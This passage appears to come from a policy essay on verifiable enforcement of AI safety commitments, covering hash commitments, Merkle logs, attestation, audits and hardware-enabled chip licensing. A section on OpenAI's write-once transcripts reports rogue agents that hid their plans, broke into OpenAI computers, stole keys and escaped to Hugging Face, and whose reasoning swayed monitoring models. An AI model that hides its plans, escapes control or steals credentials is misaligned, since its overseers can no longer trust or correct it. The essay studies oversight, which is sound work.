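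McCann's solution is to judge a program's requests rather than the program itself. The part of the system that computes can't act on the world directly. To send an e-mail, it has to produce a structured request that states the action, the requester and the details. A single boundary receives every request, checks whether the requester has the necessary permission, and carries out the action or refuses it. Operating systems already treat programs this way, since an ordinary program can't open a file without a request to the system.

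McCann calls the result coterminous governance and gives two conditions for it. Every effect the system can express must pass through the boundary, and the system must still be able to express all the computations it was built for. The second condition excludes systems that meet the first only because they can't do anything.

Rice's theorem supports this argument less than it seems to. It rules out a tool that is right about every possible program, but a company may need only a tool that is right about the programs it runs, or one that errs on the side of refusing. McCann accepts that layers of imperfect filters can make a system safe enough for many uses, and would keep these filters on top of the structural boundary.

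The structural approach also works only for questions that can be settled from the request itself. The boundary can check whether a release carries a signed MASK score below 0.50, because the answer is in the record. Sending every request through a single boundary doesn't make it any easier to judge whether OpenAI has sufficiently minimised the risk. For that question, the boundary could only check for a signed approval, which an ordinary check could also do.

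### What has a proof and what has only a test

McCann reports 454 theorems, which a companion paper proves with Rocq, a program that checks each logical step. They show that a particular system of rules meets both conditions for coterminous governance. They also show that two governed components stay governed when combined, which matters because engineers build large systems out of small ones. These results are certain for the mathematical model. To get the same certainty for its own servers, a company would have to show that the servers, including the parts that administrators can reach, behave like the model.

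Nobody has published a proof of this kind for Control Room. OpenAI's evidence that every engine has the check comes from its sweeps, which can find an engine without it but can't establish that none exists. The 35-second limit is the company's figure for the system's performance. Good tests are enough for most purposes, and a tested system that runs across a whole research operation is worth more today than a proved one that doesn't. But tests can miss cases, and a proof can rest on a false assumption about the real system.

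In *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Ruddell (2026) summarises two other proposals from 2026 that extend structural rules to groups of agents. *Institutional AI*, by Pierucci and colleagues, shifts effort from shaping what each agent wants to designing the institution in which the agents work. It uses governance graphs to set out the rules, separate software to enforce them while the agents run, and logs that nobody can alter. Ge's Layered Governance Architecture combines isolated environments for running code, a check on what an agent intends, fresh authorisation whenever one agent deals with another, and an audit log.

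Both proposals assume that models can't be trusted to police themselves, and Ruddell offers some evidence for this. Two of three instruction-following models gave no detectable warning before committing to a wrong answer, so a monitor would have had nothing to react to. Ruddell concludes that external enforcement is necessary. Three small models are too few to establish that, but a company has reason to check its own releases anyway, because people forget rules and hurry launches.

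McCann's caveat matters more for safety frameworks than any of the theorems. Structural governance guarantees that a system enforces its policy, but not that "the policy itself is correct". Even a perfect check on xAI's limit, for example, would have approved a model that scored well on MASK and sabotaged its developers' work, because the limit covered only lying.

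## Proving to outsiders which rules were in force

Google told the Midas Project that it had run extra safety evaluations on its Deep Think update, but nobody outside the company could check this. Google may have had good reasons to keep the evaluations private, since a detailed report on a model's dangerous abilities could help someone misuse them. But it could have proved that a finished report existed before the launch without publishing any of it.

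Related methods can show which policy was in force on a given day, which model produced a test score, and whether customers are using that model. The simplest method needs only a published string of characters, while others depend on special hardware and trust in its manufacturer.

### Publishing a fingerprint in advance

Cryptographic hashes like the ones Zhu used to tell framework files apart can also prove what a secret document contained. Even a trivial edit changes a file's hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. A company can publish the hash without revealing the document, because nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file.

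Suppose a developer writes a confidential rule for its release team and publishes only the hash. Three months later, an auditor asks to see the rule. (The hashes here are invented and shortened.)

| Date | What the developer does | Text of the rule | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Publishes the hash | "Block release at a score of 50 or more" | 7c1e09 |
| 1 June | Gives the auditor a file | "Block release at a score of 60 or more" | e4b2d7 |

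The auditor hashes the June file, gets e4b2d7, and knows that the text differs from the March version. The developer has either replaced the rule or handed over the wrong file. Matching hashes would have shown that the developer had written exactly this rule by 1 March. But they would still have matched if the developer had released a model that scored 70 in April, because they depend only on the text.

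The developer has to publish the hash somewhere it can't edit later, such as a newspaper or a regulator's records. If the rule is short, the developer also has to add a long random string to the file before hashing it. Otherwise a rival could work out the rule by hashing "50 or more", "51 or more" and so on until one matched the published hash.

If Google had published the hash of its Deep Think report on 11 February, the day before the launch, it could later have shown the report to a regulator and proved that the company hadn't written it in response to the Midas Project's questions. The regulator would still have to judge whether the tests in the report were any good.

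Hashes would also help with policies that a developer has withdrawn, such as the three early versions of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework that Zhu could not retrieve. If the developer had published a hash of each version, a customer who had saved a copy could prove that it was genuine, though the hashes alone could not recover the text.

A dishonest developer could publish the hashes of two rules, one with a limit of 50 and the other with a limit of 60, and later reveal whichever rule was more convenient. To prevent this, the developer needs to enter every hash in a single public list, with each entry marked as replacing the one before it.

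### A log with four entries

An append-only log is a list that its operator can add to but can't edit without being caught. Most are built on a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the entries into a single hash. Suppose a developer logs its framework (A), its test procedure (B), a test result (C) and a release decision (D). In the calculation below, the plus sign joins two strings end to end.

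```
a = hash(A)    b = hash(B)    c = hash(C)    d = hash(D)

ab = hash(a + b)              cd = hash(c + d)

root = hash(ab + cd)
```

The developer publishes the root. If the developer later edits the test procedure, b changes, which changes ab and therefore the root. Anyone who wrote down the original root can detect an edit to any of the four documents.

The tree also lets the developer prove that one document is in the log without showing the others. Suppose a customer wants to check the test result. The developer hands over C and two hashes, d and ab. The customer hashes C to get c, combines it with d to get cd, and combines that with ab. If the result matches the published root, C is in the log. The proof takes two extra hashes for a log of four entries and 20 for a log of a million.

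A similar calculation shows whether the log has only grown. In March, when it contained just A and B, its root was ab. A regulator who saved that string can ask in June for cd, combine the two, and compare the result with the new root. If they differ, the developer has changed or dropped one of the early entries.

The developer could still keep two logs and show one to the regulator and the other to customers. Each log would pass every check on its own, so the regulator and the customers would have to compare the roots they were given to detect this.

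### What web certificates show about public logs

Browsers have relied on logs like this for years. A bank's website presents visitors with a certificate, in which an organisation called a certification authority vouches that the site controls its address. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes Certificate Transparency, the system introduced in response, in which several independent organisations run public logs of certificates. Many browsers reject a certificate unless there is proof that it is in at least two logs.

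The logs let the owner of an address find a false certificate if the owner looks, but they don't stop an authority from issuing one. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that helps millions of devices find websites. Fina had no permission to do so and later said it had been running internal tests.

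Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice, because it runs some of the logs and alerts its customers to suspicious certificates. But its alerts didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses like 1.1.1.1. It also had too many certificates to review by hand, and it hadn't turned on alerts for all its own domains because its monitoring produced so much noise. It learned about the problem from outsiders in September 2025, after mishandling two earlier reports. It found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

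Some luck was involved too. Most software that looks up website addresses doesn't require certificates to be logged, so Fina could have left these out of the logs.

A safety log for AI would need someone to play the browser's role and refuse to go ahead when an entry is missing. A cloud company could decline to host a model without proof that its test result was in the log, or a bank could decline to buy access. Someone would also need to check the entries. Website owners have a commercial reason to look for false certificates in their own name, but Cloudflare still missed these for a year and a half. Nobody has such a direct interest in an AI company's release records, so a regulator or a funded watchdog would probably have to check them.

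### Remote attestation, step by step

A log preserves what a developer wrote, but outsiders may also want to know what its computers did. Remote attestation provides some evidence of that. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer that protects the programs and data inside even from the machine's own operating system. The process has four steps:

1. **Challenge.** The verifier, who might be a regulator or a customer, sends a random number, so that the developer can't reuse an old report.
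2. **Measurement.** The hardware has hashed the software it loaded into the protected environment. This hash is called the measurement.
3. **Signature.** The hardware signs the measurement and the random number with a secret key. The chip's manufacturer vouches for the key in roughly the way an authority vouches for a website.
4. **Verification.** The verifier checks the signature and the random number, then compares the measurement with the hash of the software that should be running.

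This could help detect when a company's code drifts from its published policy. If a company published the code for a release check and someone later raised the limit in the version running on its servers, the measurement would no longer match the published code. A person would still have to read the code to see whether it implemented the policy correctly, but they would know that the server had loaded that code.

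Large AI models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), so these need protection as well as the main processor. An NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode produces its own signed report, which the verifier checks along with the main processor's. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) listed the lack of support for several GPUs working together as a limitation, and judged that attestation good enough for regulators still "requires R&D". By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a system that encrypts the connections between GPUs and attests to the whole arrangement. This removes one obstacle, but training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips in many machines.

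The verifier has to trust several parties. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the evidence is only as strong as the design of the protected environment, the list of approved hashes, and the manufacturer's system for certifying its keys. Someone who steals a signing key can sign reports about software that never ran.

The check is also easier to tamper with if the developer owns the data centre where it runs. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), these environments are designed to resist attacks by software. That suits a hospital that rents a server and worries about a rogue administrator at the cloud company. But an AI developer that runs its own data centre, and is the party under suspicion here, can open the machine and tamper with the wiring. Running the check in a data centre that neither the developer nor the auditor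 owns would reduce this risk.

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need to trust a chip. They let a developer prove mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the data. For now they are orders of magnitude slower, so most practical work on auditing AI models uses protected hardware.

### Audits that keep both sides' secrets

An ordinary audit of an AI model requires one side to trust the other, because the auditor might leak a model the developer hands over, and the developer might train the model on test questions the auditor hands over. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage design to avoid this problem.

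As an optional first step, the developer compresses the model inside a protected environment, which attests that the smaller copy came from the original. Next, the auditor and the developer each verify the environment before sending it their encrypted material. The environment runs the test, releases a single overall result, and publishes a signed statement in a public log that ties the result to the hashes of the model and the test.

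The third stage covers ordinary use. A protected environment loads the model and stops if the model's hash doesn't match the one in the log. Each answer then comes with a statement that links it to the user's question, the model and the audit result. A customer who received a harmful answer could later prove to a regulator that it came from the audited model.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, compressed to fit. They tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising text and responding to toxic messages.

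| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected environment, ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Same number of processor cores, no protection | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| GPU, no protection, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

A token is a word or part of a word. Protection made the test about 2.2 times as expensive on an ordinary processor. Compared with the unprotected GPU, the protected setup cost about 48 times as much. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 fits the gap between the GPU and an *unprotected* processor.)

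Speed is a bigger problem than cost. A test that produced 500,000 tokens would cost only $29 in the protected environment, but it would take about three days, compared with 41 minutes on the GPU. Frontier models are also far larger than this one. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version using protected GPUs might reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

The gap in knowledge scores is a problem for any commitment with a threshold, because a few percentage points could decide whether a model exceeds a limit like xAI's. Part of the gap comes from compression, so the compressed copy's score doesn't necessarily apply to the full model that customers use.

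Work from 2026 makes speed look like much less of an obstacle. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU that can attest to training, fine-tuning and evaluation as well as to chat sessions. They report less than 11% overhead for common operations. They aimed for low overhead compared with confidential computing on the same equipment, so the figure probably excludes the slowdown from running in protected mode itself.

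Some training data is too large to fit in protected memory, and a developer could swap records on an ordinary disk halfway through training. The software also reads the records in random order, so an ordinary hash would have a different value each time. Chantasantitam and colleagues hash each record as the software reads it and combine the hashes in a way that doesn't depend on the order. A developer could use this to prove, without revealing the data, that it trained a model on an approved dataset.

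Schnabl and colleagues checked their protocol with a program that searches for logical flaws, and it found that the security guarantees held under their assumptions. They assume, among other things, that the Intel and NVIDIA hardware works as described and that nobody physically attacks it. They were more confident that encrypted memory would keep out an attacker with access to the machine, although they also cite several successful attacks on environments protected this way.

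Other projects attest to more of the system around a model. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the signed statement also covers the system prompt. That would let a customer check whether the test behind a score like xAI's used the same prompt as their own product. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies the same idea to safeguards, so that a company could prove it ran a particular filter on an agent's work.

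### OpenAI's write-once transcripts

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a simpler kind of record for its own research. Its guidelines for safety cases recommend storing the transcripts of AI agents so that nobody can tamper with them, for example in write-once storage, according to The Indian Express. Users can add files to such storage but can't change or delete them, usually until a set date. OpenAI wanted to protect the transcripts from accidental edits and have reliable evidence for investigating incidents.

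The agents that broke into Hugging Face show why this is useful. They tried to hide their plans, got into a cluster of OpenAI's own computers, and obtained secret keys. An agent with stolen keys might be able to delete an ordinary log of what it had done.

Good records also let a company test its safeguards on real events. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the break-in with its new monitoring switched on. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face.

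For now, most of the people and programs that can read full transcripts are inside OpenAI. Its investigative AI agents can read a whole transcript, and they alert human staff if something looks wrong. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, outlines the guidelines, which include audits, openness inside the company and public disclosure after an incident, but The Indian Express mentions no right for outsiders to read the transcripts.

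OpenAI sets the terms of outsiders' access. After the break-in, it let in three researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI limited them to one week of the two-month incident. OpenAI's own report covered the full two months in less depth.

The four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November have broader access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list that includes source code, training data and monitoring systems but doesn't mention complete transcripts. That omission could matter for Apollo Research, which will assess, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use. According to the terms quoted by thezvi, OpenAI promised that for the first stage it would show Apollo the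 behaviour its monitors had flagged. If Apollo sees only flagged behaviour, it can't find attempts the monitors missed.

Write-once storage wouldn't solve this even if OpenAI opened it to Apollo, because the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not staff's everyday use of models. OpenAI could extend the practice to internal use and publish a Merkle root and the number of transcripts each day. Publishing these wouldn't reveal what the transcripts contain, but an investigator who arrived months later could use them to check that the company had handed over every transcript in the log, unaltered.

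### False inputs, weak tests and missing activity

All of these records preserve false information as faithfully as true. METR used AI models to help analyse the Hugging Face transcripts, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the models' analysis "very credulous" because the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed it. Write-once storage would have kept that misleading reasoning unchanged. If an employee enters the wrong score by hand, a log proves only that the employee entered it on that date.

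Attestation is better in this respect because the protected environment calculates the score itself. But the developer still chooses which model to submit. It could submit a carefully safeguarded version and let its researchers use another with the safeguards removed, in which case the audit would be accurate but wouldn't apply to the model the researchers use.

An attested test can also be a poor test. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) notes that attempts to provoke bad behaviour cover only known kinds of threat. Keeping the questions secret doesn't help if they have little to do with catastrophe. The benchmarks in the *Attestable Audits* prototype, such as summarising news articles, were chosen to show that the method works.

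The hardest gap to close is activity outside the attestation system. A valid attestation proves that one protected environment ran the approved software, but the developer may have ten thousand other machines. Customers of a public product can insist on an attestation with every answer, much as browsers require logged certificates. When a company uses a model internally, there is no outside customer to do this. An outsider would need some way to know how many powerful chips the company has and what the unattested ones are doing.

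## Placing enforcement where the developer cannot change it alone

An outsider who knew how many chips a developer owned and what each one was running could report a broken rule but couldn't prevent the breach. Preventing it requires a control that the company's leaders can't switch off, unlike the technical checks that developers run today.

A technical check can stop a researcher from skipping a test, but the chief executive can tell whoever is authorized to update the rule to change it, and can replace that person if they refuse. Requiring two signatures adds little protection when both signers have the same boss. The board could object, but if the company wants to loosen the rule because a rival is close, the directors probably feel the same pressure.

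Schelling's kidnap victim solved a similar problem by handing over a confession, so that breaking his promise would hurt him. A developer could go further by letting an outsider decide whether its chips run, whether it can rent computers for a large job, or whether a change to its rules gets the required signature.

### One rule on a chip, from approval to refusal

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of a chip or server that reports or restricts how people use it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes one such mechanism, a security module that would stop an AI chip from working unless the chip had up-to-date software and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence.

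Such a licence could enforce a rule that training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure in California's SB 53, requires a regulator's approval. A hypothetical developer using 50,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would reach that limit after about 23 days of training.

Every chip needs an identity, such as the secret key it would use for attestation. Anyone can check the chip's signature with the matching public key, so the regulator can license a specific set of 50,000 chips and no others.

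The chip also needs secure boot, which means that at startup it loads only firmware (its lowest-level software) that an approved party has signed. It must reject old versions too, or the developer could reinstall firmware from before the licence check existed.

The firmware then measures use, which is complicated because the chips in a training run constantly pass results to each other. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give an example in which one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, the first would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. They propose that each chip keep a separate count for every chip that contributed and send the whole list along with the data. For a million chips,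 the list takes up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes the chips already exchange.

Once the count reaches the limit, the firmware checks for a licence. This is a short file, signed by the regulator, that lists the chips it covers and its end date. The developer can deliver the file by any route, so the chips don't need an internet connection.

The end date lets the regulator stop the run. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that a regulator can't rely on sending a stop order, because the owner controls which messages reach the chip. But the owner can't forge a renewal, so the regulator can stop the chip by not issuing one.

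| Day | Operations so far | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The chips load approved firmware and start training |
| 23 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | The chips find a licence that lasts until day 50, and continue |
| 40 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | The developer drops a safety test it had promised, and the regulator decides not to renew |
| 50 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | The licence expires and the chips stop |

On day 51 the chief executive can order staff to restart the run, but nobody at the company can produce the signature the chips require.

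The developer might try to get around the limit by saving the partly trained model just before reaching it, then loading the model again as new data to reset the count to zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that chips accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor has vouched for it or if it is old enough, perhaps three months. A developer limited to 10²⁶ operations at a time would then need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷.

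### What the main proposals would enforce

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a way to detect forbidden training after it happens. At random moments, the chip's firmware saves a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory and records its hash. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the training data, the settings and saved copies of the model. Inspectors later pick chips at random, read the hashes, and ask the developer for the transcript of the run that produced each one. A genuine transcript shows how much computation and what kind of data went into the model. Governments would also have to track who owned the chips, so that nobody could train on a secret stockpile.

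Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. Shavit calculates that for a company with 100,000 chips, about 770 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ operations within a month. For a run 13 times larger, 60 inspections a year would be enough, because the run would occupy many more of the chips. Monitoring ten million chips worldwide for runs of 10²⁵ operations would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

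However, Shavit assumes that a developer will cheat only if it can still appear to comply. This fits a company that secretly breaks a rule, but not one that openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge. In that case, detecting the training run would not help unless a law or treaty still prohibited the run, whereas a licence would expire whatever the company announced.

CNAS argues that chips already have much of what a licence needs. Apple uses on-chip security to keep unauthorised apps off the iPhone, and Google uses it to check that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Shavit mentions a closer precedent, in which Nvidia used signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. Miners eventually found ways round it. The main thing missing is protection against an owner who attacks the hardware.

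The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which seals an AI chip in a casing with a small second processor that monitors the chip and enforces rules. Approved parties could update the rules as AI changed. The second processor could limit the size of a training run, require regular safety tests during training, and encrypt the finished model so that it ran only on approved chips with particular safeguards switched on. The encryption rule is the closest to what safety frameworks promise, since many of their commitments concern safeguards at release.

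FlexHEGs could also work without a regulator. Petrie and colleagues describe "binding commitments", in which an owner sets a rule on its own chips for a fixed period and can't revoke it, while the chips let others verify that the rule is in place. A developer could lock in a promise to pause before competition from a close rival changed its mind. If the promise turned out to be a mistake, the developer would still be bound by it until the period ended.

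| Proposal | Already on chips in some form | Still to develop | Estimated time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Signed firmware, chip identity | Snapshots, a reliable test for false transcripts, a register of chips | About 232 inspectors worldwide |
| CNAS | Most of the security functions | Protection against physical attack | 18 months to 4 years of work by leading chip firms |
| FlexHEG | Encrypted computing, programmable processors | A trusted second processor, sealed casings, automatic checks on training | $10 million to $100 million for a version built by third parties; 1 to 3 years for casings that reveal tampering |

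Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would ordinarily accept a 1–2% increase in the cost of a data centre, and 5% if regulation required it. All these estimates depend on a serious effort starting. CNAS published its figure in January 2024, and almost three years later Nvidia's tools can report on its chips but not stop them.

### Where chips and legislation stand in late 2026

Nvidia's tool for this is Fleet Intelligence. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes it as open-source software that customers install on their servers and that sends chip readings to Nvidia. On the two newest generations of chips, it can also use attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine.

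Nvidia introduced the tool as an optional product. In early November 2026, the company began requiring it for Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted official partner status, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026). On 30 November, it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 processors and that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for refusing it.

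Fleet Intelligence estimates a chip's location from how long messages take to travel. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the general method. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres from the server.

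Nvidia's location check can't switch anything off. When the company confirmed in December 2025 that it had built the tool, it insisted that its processors contain "no kill switch", according to Business Standard's *Nvidia builds location-check tech to curb smuggling of restricted AI chips*. Other projects are closer to measuring use. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that monitors a chip's power consumption, and two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are working on signed records of how a model was trained.

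Congress is close to making location checks compulsory for exported chips. The Chip Security Act, as US Congress published it in May 2025, gave the commerce secretary 180 days to require them. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2025) posted that August would have allowed a year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill in March 2026, and by November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that the last senator whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to keep the measure in the final package, which both chambers still had to pass.

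In the bill's second phase, as PolicySoup's *H.R. 3447 (119th) Bill Overview* summarises it, the Commerce Department would spend a year studying further security mechanisms for chips and, if it found them appropriate, would require them within two years of finishing the study. These might include operating licences. But the bill covers only exported chips, so it would not bind a company that trains its models in Texas. It would help enforce safety commitments only indirectly, by giving chip makers a reason to build reliable chip identities and tamper protection, which a licence would also need.

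### The company that rents out the computers

A cloud provider could enforce the same rule without waiting for new chips. It knows how many chips a customer has booked and for how long, so it can calculate the largest training run the customer could do. In the invented example, 50,000 chips would stay under 10²⁶ operations if the developer booked them for 20 days, but not for 60. The provider's scheduling system would require a signed approval before assigning machines for the longer booking. If the approval expired, the provider would take the machines back, as it would from a customer who had stopped paying.

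The provider can see less than a check on the chip could. Petrie and Aarne think the provider could catch a customer that disguised one enormous training run as everyday use of a model, because training requires the machines to be connected differently. But the customer could present one long run as several unrelated ones. It could also avoid detection by training for 20 days with one provider and then moving the half-finished model to another, unless the two providers compared records.

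Governments already use cloud providers to enforce other rules. President Biden's 2023 executive order called for American cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers, though President Trump revoked it in January 2025. New US rules that took effect on 19 November 2026 aim to stop Chinese companies from getting around export controls by renting chips abroad. Chip makers can also set terms. Nvidia has asked buyers not to rent more than half of their computing power to Chinese companies, according to Infobae. It could also ask buyers to require approval for large training runs, though that would annoy some of its biggest customers.

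The arrangement fails when the provider and the developer are the same company. Google trains its Gemini models in its own data centres, so its chief executive could overrule a refusal by its cloud division. The problem is milder when the two companies are partners. Amazon rents computers to Anthropic and is a major investor in it, so refusing a large training run would cost Amazon rent and perhaps some of the value of its stake. Google also invests in Anthropic, but competes with it. If Google had to approve Anthropic's training runs, it could delay a rival's model or learn about it early.

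It would be better for the computing provider to enforce approvals and for someone else to grant them. A regulator could sign each approval, fine providers that supplied machines without one, and have an auditor compare bookings with approvals. This would work for the computers Anthropic rents. Google is its own provider, so the regulator would be fining the developer itself, and only a check in the chips would physically stop an unapproved run.

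### A key that nobody holds alone

Whether the check is in a chip or in a provider's scheduling system, somebody has to sign the approvals and any changes to the rules. If one outsider held that power, enforcement would depend on that outsider's judgment and honesty. Petrie and Aarne would have the chip accept a change only if enough members of a fixed group signed it, for example three out of five. Their pseudocode counts only valid signatures from different members of the group. Rewriting the whole system could require more signatures than slightly adjusting one number.

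A threshold signature achieves the same thing with a single signature. Each of the five parties holds a share of the signing key, and nobody holds the whole key. Any three can produce a valid signature together, but two can't.

The curve y = 7 + 2x + x² shows how someone can split a secret like this. The secret is the 7. The five holders receive the heights of the curve at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Only one curve of this kind passes through any three of those points, so any three holders can work out the secret. The first three would calculate:

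```
3 × 10  −  3 × 15  +  22  =  7
```

With only two points, a curve exists for every possible secret, so two holders together learn nothing about the secret. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. They also avoid reassembling the key. Each holder uses its share to make a partial signature, and a calculation like the one above combines three of these into a full signature.

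The chip then has to store only one public key, and the group can replace a member by issuing new shares without changing the chip. But the signature doesn't show which three holders signed, so the group needs its own record of who approved what.

How much protection this gives depends on whether the holders make up their own minds. Suppose a developer asks for an improper change and each holder independently accepts it with probability 0.2. (All the probabilities here are invented.) The chance that at least three accept is:

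```
three accept:  10 × 0.2³ × 0.8²  =  0.0512
four accept:    5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8   =  0.0064
five accept:        0.2⁵         =  0.0003
total                            ≈  0.058
```

The change passes about 5.8% of the time. If all five holders follow one person's instructions, and that person accepts with probability 0.2, the change passes 20% of the time, as if that person held the only key.

The protection is even weaker if the developer controls two of the five holders. Both will sign, so the developer needs only one of the other three. The change then passes 49% of the time, which is more often than it would with a single independent holder.

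Requiring more signatures makes improper changes less likely but also blocks more proper ones. In the next table, each holder also fails to sign a proper change with probability 0.2, perhaps because of a mistake or absence.

| Signatures required | Improper change passes | Proper change fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 26% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

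A shared key is useful only if the developer can't remove the check that requires the signature. OpenAI could divide the power to change Control Room's rules among five outside organisations, but as long as it runs the servers, it could install a version of Control Room that doesn't require their signature. The shared key therefore has to be combined with a chip or a provider that the developer can't alter.

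### Attacks, spying and abuse

Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security. This matters less when the owner is a listed American company, because many employees would have to help attack thousands of chips and then keep quiet about it. For such a company, casings that reveal tampering may be enough, because inspectors could check them for damage. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods, such as seals and cameras, to AI chips would take two to ten person-years.

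A government that seized a data centre wouldn't care about leaving traces. In that case, the flexHEG casing could permanently disable the chip when it detected an attack. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of small security blocks within each chip, each of which would check for authorisation, so that an attacker couldn't succeed by defeating just one. Someone could also sabotage a chip before it left the factory. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, find that no single technique protects well enough against this and recommend several layers of protection.

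A chip that monitors its own use could also become a tool for spying, but it can avoid this by doing the checking itself and releasing only a signed statement that the run complied. Accidental flaws are the harder problem. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress proposed chip security act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* compares such mechanisms to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with a back door for officials that the US government promoted in the 1990s. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a flaw that let others misuse it. The comparison is a little unfair, because a licence check needn't give anyone access to data, but a flaw in the check might still let an attacker shut down a data centre. Publishing the design for others to examine, as Petrie and colleagues propose, would reduce this risk but not remove it.

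Even if the mechanism works perfectly, whoever issues the licences has a great deal of power. A government could use it to stop a political opponent's chips as well as a reckless developer's. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that several countries approve every rule. They would also permanently allow chips to run some kinds of work, such as small jobs, without a licence, but if this permission contained a loophole, nobody could close it without the cooperation of the chips' owners. Requiring licences only for very large training runs seems the most important safeguard, because it would leave most users of AI chips unaffected.

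### Other countries, older chips and rules about ability

Foreign governments may refuse chips that an American regulator can stop. China's cybersecurity regulator has already summoned Nvidia for questioning about possible back doors over location checks, which can't stop a chip. CNAS replies that only a few allied countries would have to agree, because they control the supply chain for the most advanced chips. But their agreement would cover only the supply of chips. If Chinese developers trained on chips without the mechanism, American companies could still argue that the rule held them back while their rivals carried on.

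An international agreement could answer that argument, if countries had reason to comply with it. Petrie and colleagues summarise a simple model from Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. In the model, an agreement is stable if countries believe that an uncontrolled race has at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, that a country that cheats has at most a 75% chance of winning, and that winning is less than about 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power.

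A rough calculation gives the same limit. If losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, and winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, then cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01 times as much as keeping it. For a government that thought winning was worth twice as much as keeping the agreement, the result would be 1.35, and it would cheat. Politicians often talk about winning the AI race as if everything depended on it, so the condition may be hard to meet.

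Older chips are a more practical obstacle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the mechanism into all leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started now, that period would end between mid-2030 and late 2034, which is a long wait at the current pace of AI. New firmware or replacement network cards could cover some existing chips sooner, but with weaker security. Approval by cloud providers wouldn't need new hardware.

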